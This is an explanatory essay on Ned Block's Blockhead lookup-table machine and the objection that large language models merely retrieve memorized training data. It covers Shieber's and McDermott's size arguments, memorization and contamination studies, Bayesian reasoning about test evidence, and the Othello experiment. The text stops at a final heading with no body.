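# Blockhead and the memorization objection to language models trained on trillions of tokens

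## Block's lookup-table machine and the worry about training data

Blockhead is the name other writers gave to Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up replies in a store. Block, a philosopher, used the machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that something could converse as well as a person and have no intelligence. It now comes up in debates about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because companies train these programs on a large part of the public web. A model that answers an exam question correctly may be repeating an answer from its training text. The memorization objection is the more general view that what looks like competence in a language model is wholly or mostly retrieval of stored material.

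### The machine and its target

Block argued against a view of intelligence that grew out of the Turing Test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block thought judges were unreliable because they might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept a mindless one. His example of a mindless machine was a two-hundred-line program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and returning a stock question about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

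So Block repaired the view before attacking it. He dropped the judge and granted his opponents, for the sake of argument, a purely behavioural definition of a "sensible" reply. He also replaced the disposition in earlier versions with a capacity, since a paralysed person, or a clever one playing dumb, can have the capacity to reply sensibly without being disposed to do it. His "neo-Turing Test conception" identifies conversational intelligence with the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, not being brighter than someone else. He argued that the standard objections to behaviourism do not apply to this version. A thing that had the whole capacity but no intelligence would refute it, and he constructed one as follows.

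Block starts with every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour or less. English has finitely many words, so the set of these strings is finite, though it may be too large to store physically. Block calls a string sensible if it reads as a conversation in which one particular party always makes a reasonable contribution. A large, clever and well-funded team lists all the sensible strings, using its own judgement about what counts as reasonable. Nonsense, for example, is a reasonable reply to a request for nonsense. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers give the machine one personality with one history. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, in which case they record what she might say if he sat her down at a teletype to answer silly questions.

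The machine then only has to look up its replies. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine searches the list for strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator types C. The machine looks for strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and it continues this way until the hour is up. Because it matches the whole conversation so far and not just the last remark, it can come back to something the interrogator mentioned forty minutes earlier. The list contains every sensible string, so it has an entry for whatever the interrogator types next.

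Block also gave a tree version. The top of the tree holds every possible opening remark, and the programmers write one reply to each. Under each reply, they list every remark the interrogator could make next, again with one reply to each, and so on. A conversation is a path through the tree. The tree avoids storing the same opening in many strings and removes the random choice, but the machine still computes only its place in the tree.

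Block's argument does not depend on the test lasting an hour or being typed. A longer test would need a longer list. If a creature's senses deliver only finitely many distinguishable inputs, programmers could in principle list sequences of sights and sounds too, and use the list to control a robot. The list would not cover events after it was compiled, but Block replied that a system can be intelligent without knowing the news, and that the programmers could always simulate a Robinson Crusoe who had missed the last twenty-five years.

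Block said the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because every clever reply is the work of its programmers. He concluded that psychologism is true, the thesis that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. In full, the thesis is that two systems could match in everything they do, and in everything they would do if circumstances were different, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all.

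Psychologism is only the claim that some kinds of processing disqualify the behaviour they produce from counting as intelligent. It does not require intelligent beings to work as humans do. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and whose psychology turns out to be engineered quite differently from ours, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny them intelligence. Whether a language model's processing is of a disqualifying kind depends on the model's internal workings, and transcripts are at best indirect evidence of those.

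### Trillions of tokens

A language model generates its replies without programmers writing them out. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2024) report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that govern this computation.

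The model's parameters start out random, so its first predictions are no better than chance. The training program then takes a passage from the corpus, say one that begins "The cat is on the", compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After billions of these steps, the predictions are good for most kinds of text. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, appends it, and repeats the computation on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

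Developers usually add a second training stage, which uses human ratings to make the model's output more helpful. After that, the parameters stay fixed. Without a search tool, the model has no copy of the training text to consult, so anything it retrieves from that text must come from its parameters.

Meta released an 8-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model in April 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, puts the training corpus at about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2. That is nearly 1,900 tokens for each parameter in the 8-billion-parameter version. Around a quarter of the corpus was mathematical and reasoning text and 17% was code, both common subjects of language model tests. Meta removed repeated web addresses, near-identical documents, and lines that recurred more than six times within a batch of 30 million documents.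 This reduces exact repeats, but a question that ten websites each worded differently could well remain in the corpus.

The more text a model is trained on, the more likely it is that the text included any given question and its answer, and the weaker a correct answer becomes as evidence of ability. Millière and Buckner compare the model to a student who copies from an answer key found online. They also cite experiments in which neural networks learned millions of labels that the experimenters had assigned at random, which is possible only through memorization because there is no principle to discover. They think language models are more than Blockheads, but they propose treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis, the default explanation until evidence refutes it.

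*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a version of the challenge in which models store the answers to a great many questions and use shallow heuristics to adapt those answers to new prompts. This version is harder to refute because it does not require every question to have been in the training data.

Some familiar slogans about language models are ambiguous about whether a model looks up its output or works it out. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system for haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms from its training data. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, separates two readings. On the first, the model combines tokens in line with their statistics in the corpus, which describes its task. On the second, it draws its output from a learned lookup table, which is a claim about its method, and only this reading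 amounts to the memorization objection. A model could predict the next token by either method, so the fact that it does so doesn't show which one it uses.

### From copying to calculating

Suppose a model is given a made-up school problem: Maria buys six boxes of twelve eggs and breaks five eggs, so how many are left? The model could reach the answer, 67, in several ways.

The model may have copied the problem and its answer word for word from its training text. The usual check is to feed in the start of a training passage and see whether the model continues it exactly. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) counted a passage as memorized if a model given its first 32 tokens produced the next 32 exactly. Most of the memorized passages had at least six duplicates in the corpus, and the natural-language text among these was largely webpage boilerplate, liturgy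 and software licences.

The model may have made a near-copy of training text that had Anna in place of Maria and "a dozen" in place of "twelve", with the same answer, 67. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of match using a chosen length, a measure of the distance between two sequences, and a tolerance. A sequence counts as present in the data if some training sequence of that length lies within the tolerance. A tolerance of zero requires a verbatim match.

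Near-copies also affect what a model stores. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) summarizes research on "mosaic memory", which found that models piece memories together from partly overlapping passages as well as from exact repeats. Such passages are common. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in the Pile, a large public training corpus, a tenth of the sequences repeated 32 times have more than 32 further near-duplicates. Counting only exact copies can therefore badly understate a model's exposure to a passage.

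Or the model may have filled in a template. If the corpus held many problems about someone who buys *a* boxes of *b* things and breaks *c* of them, always with the answer *a* × *b* − *c*, the model could have fitted the new numbers into the pattern without having seen Maria's problem. Prashanth and colleagues call this reconstruction. They note that a model can reproduce the sequence "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3" perfectly even if it never appeared in training, because it has only one logical continuation. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model, likewise attributes high word-for-word recall of tables, recipe lists and contents pages to template learning. So even an exact match with the training text doesn't prove that the model stored those words.

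Finally, the model may have applied a general procedure rather than retrieved an answer. It would then have identified from the wording which quantities matter, and would also have answered correctly if Maria had returned two of the boxes first. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the plainest example, a model that correctly adds two numbers even though the equation was not in its training data. Yetman illustrates the difference with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12. The table has no entry for 13 × 12, but a method for multiplying would produce the answer.

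The line between templates and procedures is not sharp, and much of the dispute concerns cases near it. Some critics accept that an exact table cannot handle new inputs and instead propose "approximate retrieval", in which inputs with shared features fall into the same bucket. Yetman illustrates this with an English-French translator that files words by their pairs of letters. The word "kitty" is new to the translator, but its letter pairs match those of "kitten" best, so the translator returns *chaton*. Yetman replies that a system that sorts new inputs by learned features already uses representations, so it is not an alternative to them.

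That seems right but incomplete. Such a translator is certainly not Block's machine, but if it had no better bucket for "kitchen", it would also translate that word as *chaton* ("kitten"). A critic can therefore accept the word "representation" and still doubt the translator's competence.

### Seen, stored and used

Explaining a particular answer by retrieval means claiming that the material was in the training data, verbatim or in some looser form, that the model stored it, and that the model used the stored material to produce the answer. Evidence for one of these claims is not yet evidence for the others. The probability that all three are true is the probability that the material was there, times the probability that the model stored it given that it was there, times the probability that the model used it given both, so it can't exceed the smallest of the three factors.

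Cooper and colleagues stress that models do not memorize all their training data. They also caution that a failed attempt to extract a passage does not prove the passage was not memorized, because the parameters may still encode it in a way that the attempt did not reach. Models can also learn what a text says without storing its wording. *FictionalQA* (2025), a study built around a dataset for separating kinds of memorization, reports that models very often learn a fact without memorizing verbatim any document that contains it.

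A model also may not use what it has stored. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, trained BERT, an early language model that fills in masked words, on Wikipedia text mixed with part of a labelled test set, and held back the rest of the set. They measured memorization by how much better the model filled in missing labels for the included items than for the held-back ones. They then trained the model further on the task and measured the same gap in task performance, which they called exploitation.

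In one run on a five-label classification test, memorization was 15% and exploitation was below 1%. When the corpus held 200 copies of the test data, the figures rose to 60% and almost 40%. These were small models trained on at most 600 million tokens, and Magar and Schwartz warned that some results might not carry over to larger ones. Still, the experiment shows that a model can memorize test data almost without exploiting it.

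The claims also call for different methods. If the developer has published the corpus, investigators can search it to establish that a passage is present. Getting the model to output the passage, called extraction, provides evidence about whether the model has stored it. It is hardest to establish that the model uses the passage, because investigators have to alter the question and see how the model answers, or look inside the model.

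### How far a correct answer shifts the odds

Bayes' rule in its odds form makes it possible to say how much a test result is worth. Let G be the hypothesis that a model answers a certain kind of question by a general procedure, R the hypothesis that it answers by retrieval, and E a correct answer. Then

P(G | E) / P(R | E) = [P(E | G) / P(E | R)] × [P(G) / P(R)]

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio in the first square bracket. If both hypotheses predict the result about equally well, that ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

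Suppose, using invented numbers, that on questions from the training data a general procedure would be right with probability 0.90 and retrieval with probability 0.85. A correct answer then multiplies the odds in favour of the general procedure by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so someone who began at even odds moves from 50% to just over 51%. Now suppose that on new questions the general procedure still scores 0.90 but retrieval scores only 0.10. A correct answer then multiplies the odds by 9, and the same person moves from 50% to 90%. If the answers are independent, it takes 39 correct answers in a row on questions from the training data to shift the odds as far as one correct answer on a new question. A wrong answer on a new question divides the odds by 9.

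Cooper and colleagues ran an experiment in which the ratio was 1, though they were testing for memorization, not competence. They told an instruction-following version of OLMo 2, an open model with a public training corpus, to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. It succeeded equally often on both. Someone who looked only at the training passages might have taken the success as proof of memorization, but the model was copying from the prompt.

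The favourable ratio of 9 depends on the questions being new. If half of them had been in the training data, retrieval would score 0.475 on average, and the ratio would drop to about 1.9. Whether a question counts as new also depends on the kind of retrieval. Maria's problem with fresh numbers is new for a model that copies, but a model that fills in templates might still get it right almost every time, so a test can rule out copying without ruling out template-filling.

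Block's machine is the limiting case of memorization because its list has a reply for every conversation. No question is new to it, so it would do as well as Aunt Bertha on any test of conversation. The likelihood ratio is 1 on every such test, which is why Block had to argue from the machine's workings. A language model's training text, however large, stops at a cutoff date (the end of 2023 for Llama 3) and leaves out many questions. The model's behaviour can therefore count as evidence if someone can establish which questions were left out.

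## Whether any table of stored replies could be large enough

The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could ever make or store its list. Block raised this himself, as the sixth objection he answered, and supplied the arithmetic.

### Counting the conversations

The psychologist George Miller and his co-authors had estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences. Block supposed, "utterly arbitrarily" in his words, that 10^15 of them also make sense, and he allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. Each of the 100 places can hold any of the 10^15 sentences, so there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

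That figure is an upper bound, since many strings of meaningful sentences are not sensible conversations. The tree version of the machine gives something closer to a lower bound. It stores one reply to each remark, so only the interrogator's 50 remarks create new branches, which leaves (10^15)^50 = 10^750 branches. The machine needs all of them unless it ignores part of what the interrogator types.

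Block also suggested holding the test in Basic English, a version of the language with 850 words. Even if this cut the number of meaningful sentences from 10^15 to a million, the tree would still have 10^300 branches. It would shrink to ten trillion only if the interrogator had fewer than two possible remarks to choose from at each turn, because 1.8^50 is already about six trillion.

### Why Block was not worried

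Block was arguing against the neo-Turing Test conception, which was a claim about the concept of intelligence. Such a claim must hold in every case that can be coherently described, so his machine refutes it even if the machine would not fit in the universe. A defender might instead claim that a law of psychology links intelligence to sensible replies. Block answered that his machine might break the physical laws that limit how much information a space can hold and still leave the laws of human psychology unchanged.

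Block was not the first to argue from a table that is possible only in principle. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, quotes a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy that a machine with prepared responses "to all possible input stimuli" would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the ordinary sense. According to McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, they wanted a definition that considered how a machine arrives at its responses. This is close to Block's psychologism, which came twenty-five years later.

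Block's argument works against a definition of thinking but against little else. McDermott reports a reply by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who find no sign that Turing meant to define thinking. In their view, he needed only to claim that any actual machine that does well in his test thinks, and a table too large to exist is not a counterexample to that claim. The memorization objection to language models is also about actual machines, so the table's size matters to it in a way that it did not matter to Block.

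Another objection was that the test should have no fixed length, so that the programmers could not know how long to make the strings. Block replied that people die, and that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years. He also imagined a machine whose conversations loop back to the beginning after a thousand years, which might satisfy an interrogator who could remember only two hundred. He agreed that people could probably go on for ever given unlimited memory and patience, but replied that describing this ideal means treating memory and motivation as inner mechanisms, which a behaviourist may not do.

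The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the other objection at a conference in 1978. He proposed counting sensible replies as intelligence only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step of a task multiplies the resources needed. Block pointed out that this is a condition on internal processing, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. The condition is also ambiguous about whether a system must avoid the explosion at every length or only postpone it. People may fail the stricter version, because human thinking may only postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful. A trimmed version of Block's machine may meet the weaker one.

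### How long a table could last

Shieber, a computer scientist, grants that Block's machine is conceptually possible. He calculates how long a test it could pass in the actual universe.

He starts by estimating how many different things an interrogator could say. By his figures, English carries about one bit per character, or five per word, and people speak about 200 words a minute. That is roughly 17 bits a second, so every extra second multiplies the number of possible interrogations by about 100,000. If the table needs at least one bit for each of them, a store of N bits can cover at most log2 N bits of the interrogator's talk.

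Shieber estimated N by allowing one bit in every cube with sides of 10^-35 metres, the scale below which physicists expect any attempt to store information to create a black hole. He took the universe to be at most 15 billion light years across. This gives about 10^184 bits, which he rounded up to 10^200. The logarithm is about 670 bits, or some 140 words, which take less than a minute to speak. Mistakes in the physics hardly affect the result because it depends only on the logarithm of N. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the table would cover about 800 words, or less than five minutes of speech.

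Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the estimate by requiring replies to arrive in time, since a store the size of the universe is useless if a signal takes billions of years to cross it. He also tried a limit from work on quantum gravity, under which the information a region can hold depends on its surface area rather than its volume.

| Store | Longest test it could pass |
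|---|---|
| The whole universe, with no allowance for signals to travel | 36.6 seconds |
| The same density, with signals arriving in time | about 27 seconds |
| The surface-area limit, with signals arriving in time | about 18 seconds |
| A one-mile radius, at a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Making the universe ten times older would add 0.6 seconds to the first figure. Block also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case creatures the size of electrons could record the whole list in a space the size of a human head. Shieber notes that the surface-area limit holds however finely matter divides, which counts against this speculation.

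A judge asks only a few of the possible questions, and a small table could hold the answers to those. To infer from these answers how the machine would handle questions the judge didn't ask, Shieber imagines throwing darts at random at a black board with one red region. If 75 out of 100 darts land on red, red probably covers more than half the board. Similarly, suppose a judge draws *k* conversations at random from all possible conversations, and the machine handles at least three-quarters of them sensibly. If it could handle less than half of all possible conversations sensibly, the probability of doing this well would be below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

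No judge, however, draws conversations at random from everything it is possible to say. People say hello and ask about the weather. Shieber expects a judge who adapts new questions to earlier answers to do better than random sampling, and that may well be true of a suspicious judge. But he also says that a judge who keeps to topics the programmers have prepared learns nothing about the machine's general ability.

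Pruss (2024) would add a rule to the test restricting the machine's memory to within an order of magnitude of a human's. This would exclude Block's machine and a table with the best move for each of the roughly 10^40 legal chess positions, but not a modest table with a program attached.

A small program can solve more problems than any table could hold answers for. There are 10^120 possible columns of ten numbers with up to twelve digits each, about as many as the bits that the universe could store under the surface-area limit. Yet a child who knows the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying can add any of them. Someone who reliably adds columns drawn at random must therefore be using a method, though this doesn't settle whether they understand addition.

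### Who would write it

McDermott, also a computer scientist, gets a much larger tree than Block's because his judge can type up to 500 characters at a time. The 95 printable characters allow about 7.3 × 10^988 such inputs, nearly all gibberish. So he limits the judge mostly to the 10,000 most common words, allowing some invented words and punctuation, and estimates that this leaves 3.3 × 10^367 possible inputs for a single remark. He puts the tree for fifty exchanges at about 10^17,500 nodes, though his own factors multiply to more than 10^18,350. The table must also store typing times, or the judge might notice that Aunt Bertha divides 40803 by 203 as quickly as she adds 347 and 702.

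McDermott's main objection is to Block's team of programmers. Suppose an actor pretends to be the program and answers the judge live, which is plainly cheating. Then suppose that 10^367 actors each record a reply to a different opening remark, and the judge receives the one that fits. The judge would still be talking to actors, only with a delay. The actors could work two remarks ahead, then three, and finally record the whole hour in advance. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the cheating stops, so he concludes that a table written by people would only relay their thinking.

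Block can point out that in his machine, no signal from the interrogator ever reaches the people who think up the replies, whereas in McDermott's early stages the actors learn what the judge has just said and prepare for what might come next. By the last stage, however, the actors have finished their work before the judge types anything. Block also held that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, with no authors.

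McDermott proposes a way to make the table without anyone writing the replies. He starts from a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind, which he asks his opponents to accept as possible. Compilers, the programs that translate code for a computer to run, sometimes "unroll" a loop by writing out its repeated steps one after another. Because the test lasts only an hour, enough unrolling would turn the model into a table of replies. The behaviour stays the same throughout, and McDermott can find no step at which the program would lose its intelligence, so he concludes that the table might be intelligent. His argument assumes that rewriting a program without changing its outputs can't change its mental states, which contradicts psychologism.

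### Prompts and training text

The same kind of count applies to language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10^5)^100 = 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. A training corpus of about 10^13 tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's, contains at most 10^13 different 100-token passages, because at most one starts at each token. It can therefore contain at most one in 10^487 of the possible prompts.

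Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so a fairer count would leave them out. If only two tokens could sensibly come next at each position, there would still be 2^100 prompts, or about 10^30, which is 10^17 times the number of passages in the corpus. Real English offers more choice than that if Shieber's figure of five bits per word is even roughly right. The corpus could cover every sensible prompt only if the average number of choices per token fell to about 1.35.

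No language model is an exact Blockhead, because its training text lacks almost all the entries and its parameters could not hold them. The model still produces an output for every one of the 10^500 prompts, so it must compute those outputs. But this does not show that the outputs are any good, and a system that finds the stored question most like the new one and returns its answer is also computing.

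### A small table and a bag of tricks

Block also considered a smaller machine. He had designed his list to perform perfectly, but people misread sentences, get bored, and sometimes complain about the test. He suggested that a machine that only had to do as well as most people might need just "a relatively small number of trees plus a bag of tricks" of the kind in Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program. Block conceded that tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion. But they might postpone it beyond the length of any conversation the machine has to hold.

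McDermott rejects programming shortcuts that shrink the table. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine for the name. An exhaustive tree needs a separate branch for every possible name, whereas a program could put the name in a storage slot and use one branch for all of them. McDermott rules out this and all other tricks because he thinks anyone who uses them is no longer building a table but doing AI research, and doing it badly. He adds that storage slots would not do much to shrink a tree of 10^17,500 nodes, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a nearly exhaustive program could pass the Turing test.

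That demand is fair for a machine that has to handle everything a judge might type. A language model can look competent while handling much less, because people ask some questions more often than others. Let *p*(*q*) be the probability that someone asks question *q*. The share of questions asked that a table can answer is the sum of *p*(*q*) over the questions it stores. If all possible questions were equally likely, that share would be the number stored divided by the number possible, which is practically zero. If a few million questions and their close variants make up most of what people ask, a table that stores them could answer most questions asked. Exam questions are especially likely to cluster, since examiners draw on a shared syllabus and on one another's papers.

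The length of the exchange matters too. Suppose a table has a suitable entry for 90% of the remarks at each turn. It will answer nine out of ten single questions. In a conversation of fifty remarks, each of which depends on what came before, the chance that it has a suitable entry every time is 0.9^50, or about half of one per cent. The rapid growth in the number of possible conversations therefore defeats the table over an hour's conversation but does little harm in an exam made up of separate short questions.

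When the table has no entry, the answer has to come from tricks, which vary greatly in what they can do. Changing the names in a stored answer is a trick like Weizenbaum's. Working out which numbers in an unfamiliar problem to multiply and which to subtract is much harder to dismiss as a trick. The less a model stores, the more of its success must come from this second kind of processing, so it matters how much a model stores and how it handles a question it has not stored, and counting the possible prompts does not settle either question.

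## What makes the table unintelligent, and whether language models share it

Block called his machine unintelligent for two reasons: its replies reflect only the intelligence of the people who wrote them, and its own processing is too simple. A language model could have one of these faults without the other.

### Echoes

Block compares the machine with a two-way radio. If an intelligent person is at the other end, the radio emits sensible replies to whatever one says, but nobody attributes them to the radio. The machine also conveys other people's intelligence, but its programmers never hear the question, so the machine itself has the capacity to reply. The radio lacks this capacity, which is why Block needed the machine for his argument.

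A person, like the table, can relay replies that others devised. Someone who knows only English could memorize replies in Chinese. Block adds that a person with a photographic memory and little intelligence could hold a brilliant philosophical conversation if a team of philosophers supplied the strings.

Block's best-known example answers the objection that he has merely redefined "intelligent", since people normally judge intelligence by inputs and outputs. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving first against one and second against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. Anyone who discovers the method, which Jones found in a comic book, stops taking the games as a sign of genius without changing what "genius" means. Block also cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam's suggestion that a thing can have all the usual marks of a natural kind and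 still not belong to it, as fool's gold is not gold.

Jones might still be a genius, since his trick only makes the games worthless as evidence of his ability. Likewise, if investigators find that a language model copied an answer, they should stop counting that answer in its favour, but they have not shown that the model couldn't have worked it out.

### Richness

Echoing its programmers cannot be the machine's basic fault, since Block thinks a machine that arose by accident, with no programmers to echo, would be no more intelligent than the programmed one. Both machines are unintelligent because their processing is "of the most elementary sort". Echoing also doesn't rule out intelligence, since a student can recite a textbook proof that she fully understands.

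Block calls what the table lacks "richness" and says it may have something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning, though he wishes he could say more. He defends this incomplete account with an analogy: if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, one could reject it without having a theory of life. That is fair for a case as clear as a paper clip, but a language model is a less clear case. It does billions of multiplications to produce one token, and Block's account leaves open whether that computation has the right kind of richness.

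Block does not think a large amount of computation is enough for intelligence. Near the end of his paper, he describes a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body, and another that works from a description of your psychological mechanisms. Neither stores any replies. Block suspects that both are unintelligent because they manipulate descriptions of your thinking and do no thinking themselves, though he admits that he only sketches the argument. So someone could agree that a language model is not a lookup table and still deny that it is intelligent, perhaps because it only predicts what a writer would say. That would be a different objection from the memorization one, and evidence about retrieval would not settle it.

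### Which side a trained model falls on

Block first answers the objection that his argument proves too much, since one could say of any intelligent machine that its intelligence belongs to its programmers. He replies that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child however hard the parents worked to produce it. His table, by contrast, can answer with a clever pun only if someone on the team thought of that pun for that conversation and put it on the tape.

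Engineers write a general learning program to train a language model, so on Block's reply any intelligence in the resulting model would not be theirs. But people also wrote the training text. When a model repeats a joke from a web forum, the credit belongs to whoever posted it, just as a programmer gets the credit for the pun Block's machine makes.

Who deserves the credit therefore varies from one output to the next. If the corpus contained the problem about Maria's eggs and its answer, 67, word for word, the credit belongs to whoever wrote the exercise. If the model fitted new numbers into a familiar template, whoever wrote the template supplied the method, and the model did the substitution and the sum. If nobody had written anything close to the problem, there is no one but the model to credit.

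Learning also doesn't by itself distinguish a language model from a lookup table. A program that records every question and answer it is given, and returns the answer when the question is repeated, has learned something but is still a lookup table. The distinction depends on whether training left the model with stored answers or with ways of working them out.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, discusses the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that nothing counts as a belief unless its holder can revise it in response to evidence. This would seem to rule out beliefs in language models, whose parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn within a prompt. For example, a model that has just read the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi will often do better when asked for Marie Curie's. This example is weak, since the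 first two answers may only show the model what sort of reply the user wants. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that current models do not carry this learning over to the next conversation.

Patel and Pavlick's (2022) colour experiment is stronger evidence. According to Yetman, they gave a GPT model sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the experimenters shuffled the pairs at random. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that each code went with a different name but the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model scored 36%. The rotated pairs are unlikely to occur on the web, so stored pairs can't easily explain the result. The model still failed on almost two-thirds of the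 colours, although the strict marking would have counted "wine" as wrong where the key had "dark red".

### Whether the fault shows in behaviour

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine is unintelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He argues that the example supports a version of behaviourism, and follows Wittgenstein in holding that, as far as psychology is concerned, the inner processes may be chaotic.

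But Block designed the machine to type what an intelligent person might type, whatever the interrogator says, so any fault in its linguistic behaviour must lie outside the transcript. A defender of Ben-Yami could point to how people act on words away from the keyboard, such as by fetching a book they have offered to lend or looking out of the window when someone asks about the rain. A machine on a teletype doesn't do these things, but Block's robot, which works from a list of sights and sounds, would.

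The defender could instead describe the behaviour more broadly. A spectator who can see both of Jones's boards knows that he is relaying moves without looking inside his head, and someone who watched the programmers fill the tape could likewise say that the machine plays recordings and never answers anyone. This works for the machine that Block's team built, but not for the one that came about by accident, which types exactly the same replies and has no such history. The defender must accept that the accidental machine is intelligent, find some other fault in what it does, or look inside it.

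The choice between Block and Ben-Yami matters less for language models. Unlike Block's machine, a model that relied on retrieval would give wrong answers to some questions. Both philosophers therefore have reason to run the same tests, though Ben-Yami would count the failures as part of what it is to lack intelligence and Block would take them as evidence of how the model works.

### Blockhead as the null hypothesis

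Millière and Buckner take their method from comparative psychology, the study of animal minds. Researchers in that field follow a rule called Morgan's Canon, under which they should not credit an animal with a higher faculty if a lower one explains its behavior. The usual lower explanations for animals are reflexes and simple conditioning, and Millière and Buckner propose memory lookup as the counterpart for AI.

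Millière and Buckner think language models are more than Blockheads because the models can blend patterns from their training text flexibly enough to produce something new. They do not think it counts against a model that its patterns come from elsewhere. They point to empiricist philosophers, including Hume, who held that sufficiently flexible copying from past experience could be the basis of intelligence and even creativity.

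The significance of rejecting the null hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis includes. If it covers only Block's exact table, it can be rejected without a test because there are too many possible prompts to store, but this shows little about competence. If it also includes shortcuts that adapt stored answers to new questions, it is closer to what critics believe and much harder to reject. Tests might also reject it for a model's arithmetic but not for its answers about law, so a single verdict on "language models" may be too coarse.

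### Several things called a lookup table

Any function with finitely many inputs can be written out as a table, whatever method computes it. In this sense a pocket calculator is a lookup table, and so is a language model with a fixed limit on prompt length. We can't learn how either of them works from this fact.

Yetman is concerned with tables as a method of producing outputs. In the strict version, training has stored pairs of inputs and outputs in the parameters, and the model retrieves an output without generating it. In a looser version, retrieval is approximate, and "kitty" is grouped with "kitten". In a third version, from the writer Ted Chiang, a language model is a "blurry JPEG" of the web. It keeps a compressed version of the text and fills in the lost detail plausibly, so it seems to be expressing ideas in new words.

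Yetman says of compression, as he does of approximate retrieval, that it is not an alternative to representations. By a representation he means, roughly, an internal state that carries information about something, is usable by the system, and helps to cause robust behaviour concerning that thing. A map of Toronto meets these conditions for a driver who navigates by it, but not for someone who only uses it to mop up milk. He argues that a model may acquire such states through compression. Describing a model as a compressor therefore leaves open whether it is competent.

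Yetman cites an experiment with the board game Othello against the strict version, as do Goldstein and Levinstein. Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model on millions of games, written only as lists of moves, with no rules and no picture of the board. Its continuations were legal up to 99.99% of the time. An Othello game can open in four ways, so they retrained the model without any games that began with one of them, which removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. On test games from the full tree, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time. A table of complete games would have had no entry for any game with the missing opening.

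This is good evidence that the model was not looking up whole games. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the researchers generated the training data from a game with exact rules and could remove a known part of it, which is hard to do with text from the web. The score also measured only whether moves were legal, not whether they were good.

Goldstein and Levinstein answer the memorization challenge with the experiment and with a study in which a small network first memorized sums and later switched to a general method of adding. They also argue that a model that memorized everything could still represent the world, if representation only requires internal states that carry information about the world. Memorization is a threat only on more demanding accounts, which require the system to have a robust model of its subject or to reason about it. They also ask whether ChatGPT has beliefs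 and desires. They find that models have internal representations, but leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require.

Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, uses a lookup table to argue that language models are not conscious. Suppose a theory counts a language model as conscious because of its internal workings. If a table that gives identical outputs replaces the model, the theory's prediction changes while the behavioural evidence stays the same, which Hoel takes to falsify the theory. A theory that looks only at outputs avoids this problem, but he calls it trivial because no experiment could ever contradict it. In reply, julianrdcosta, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, calculates that the table for one fairly small model, Pythia-12b, would take up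 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes, and objects that a table nobody can build provides no behaviour to compare. Hoel answers that a substitute need not be buildable, and that his proof also works with other systems that are closer to language models. Since the dispute is about consciousness, a model could still solve new problems by a general method even if Hoel is right.

### People recite too

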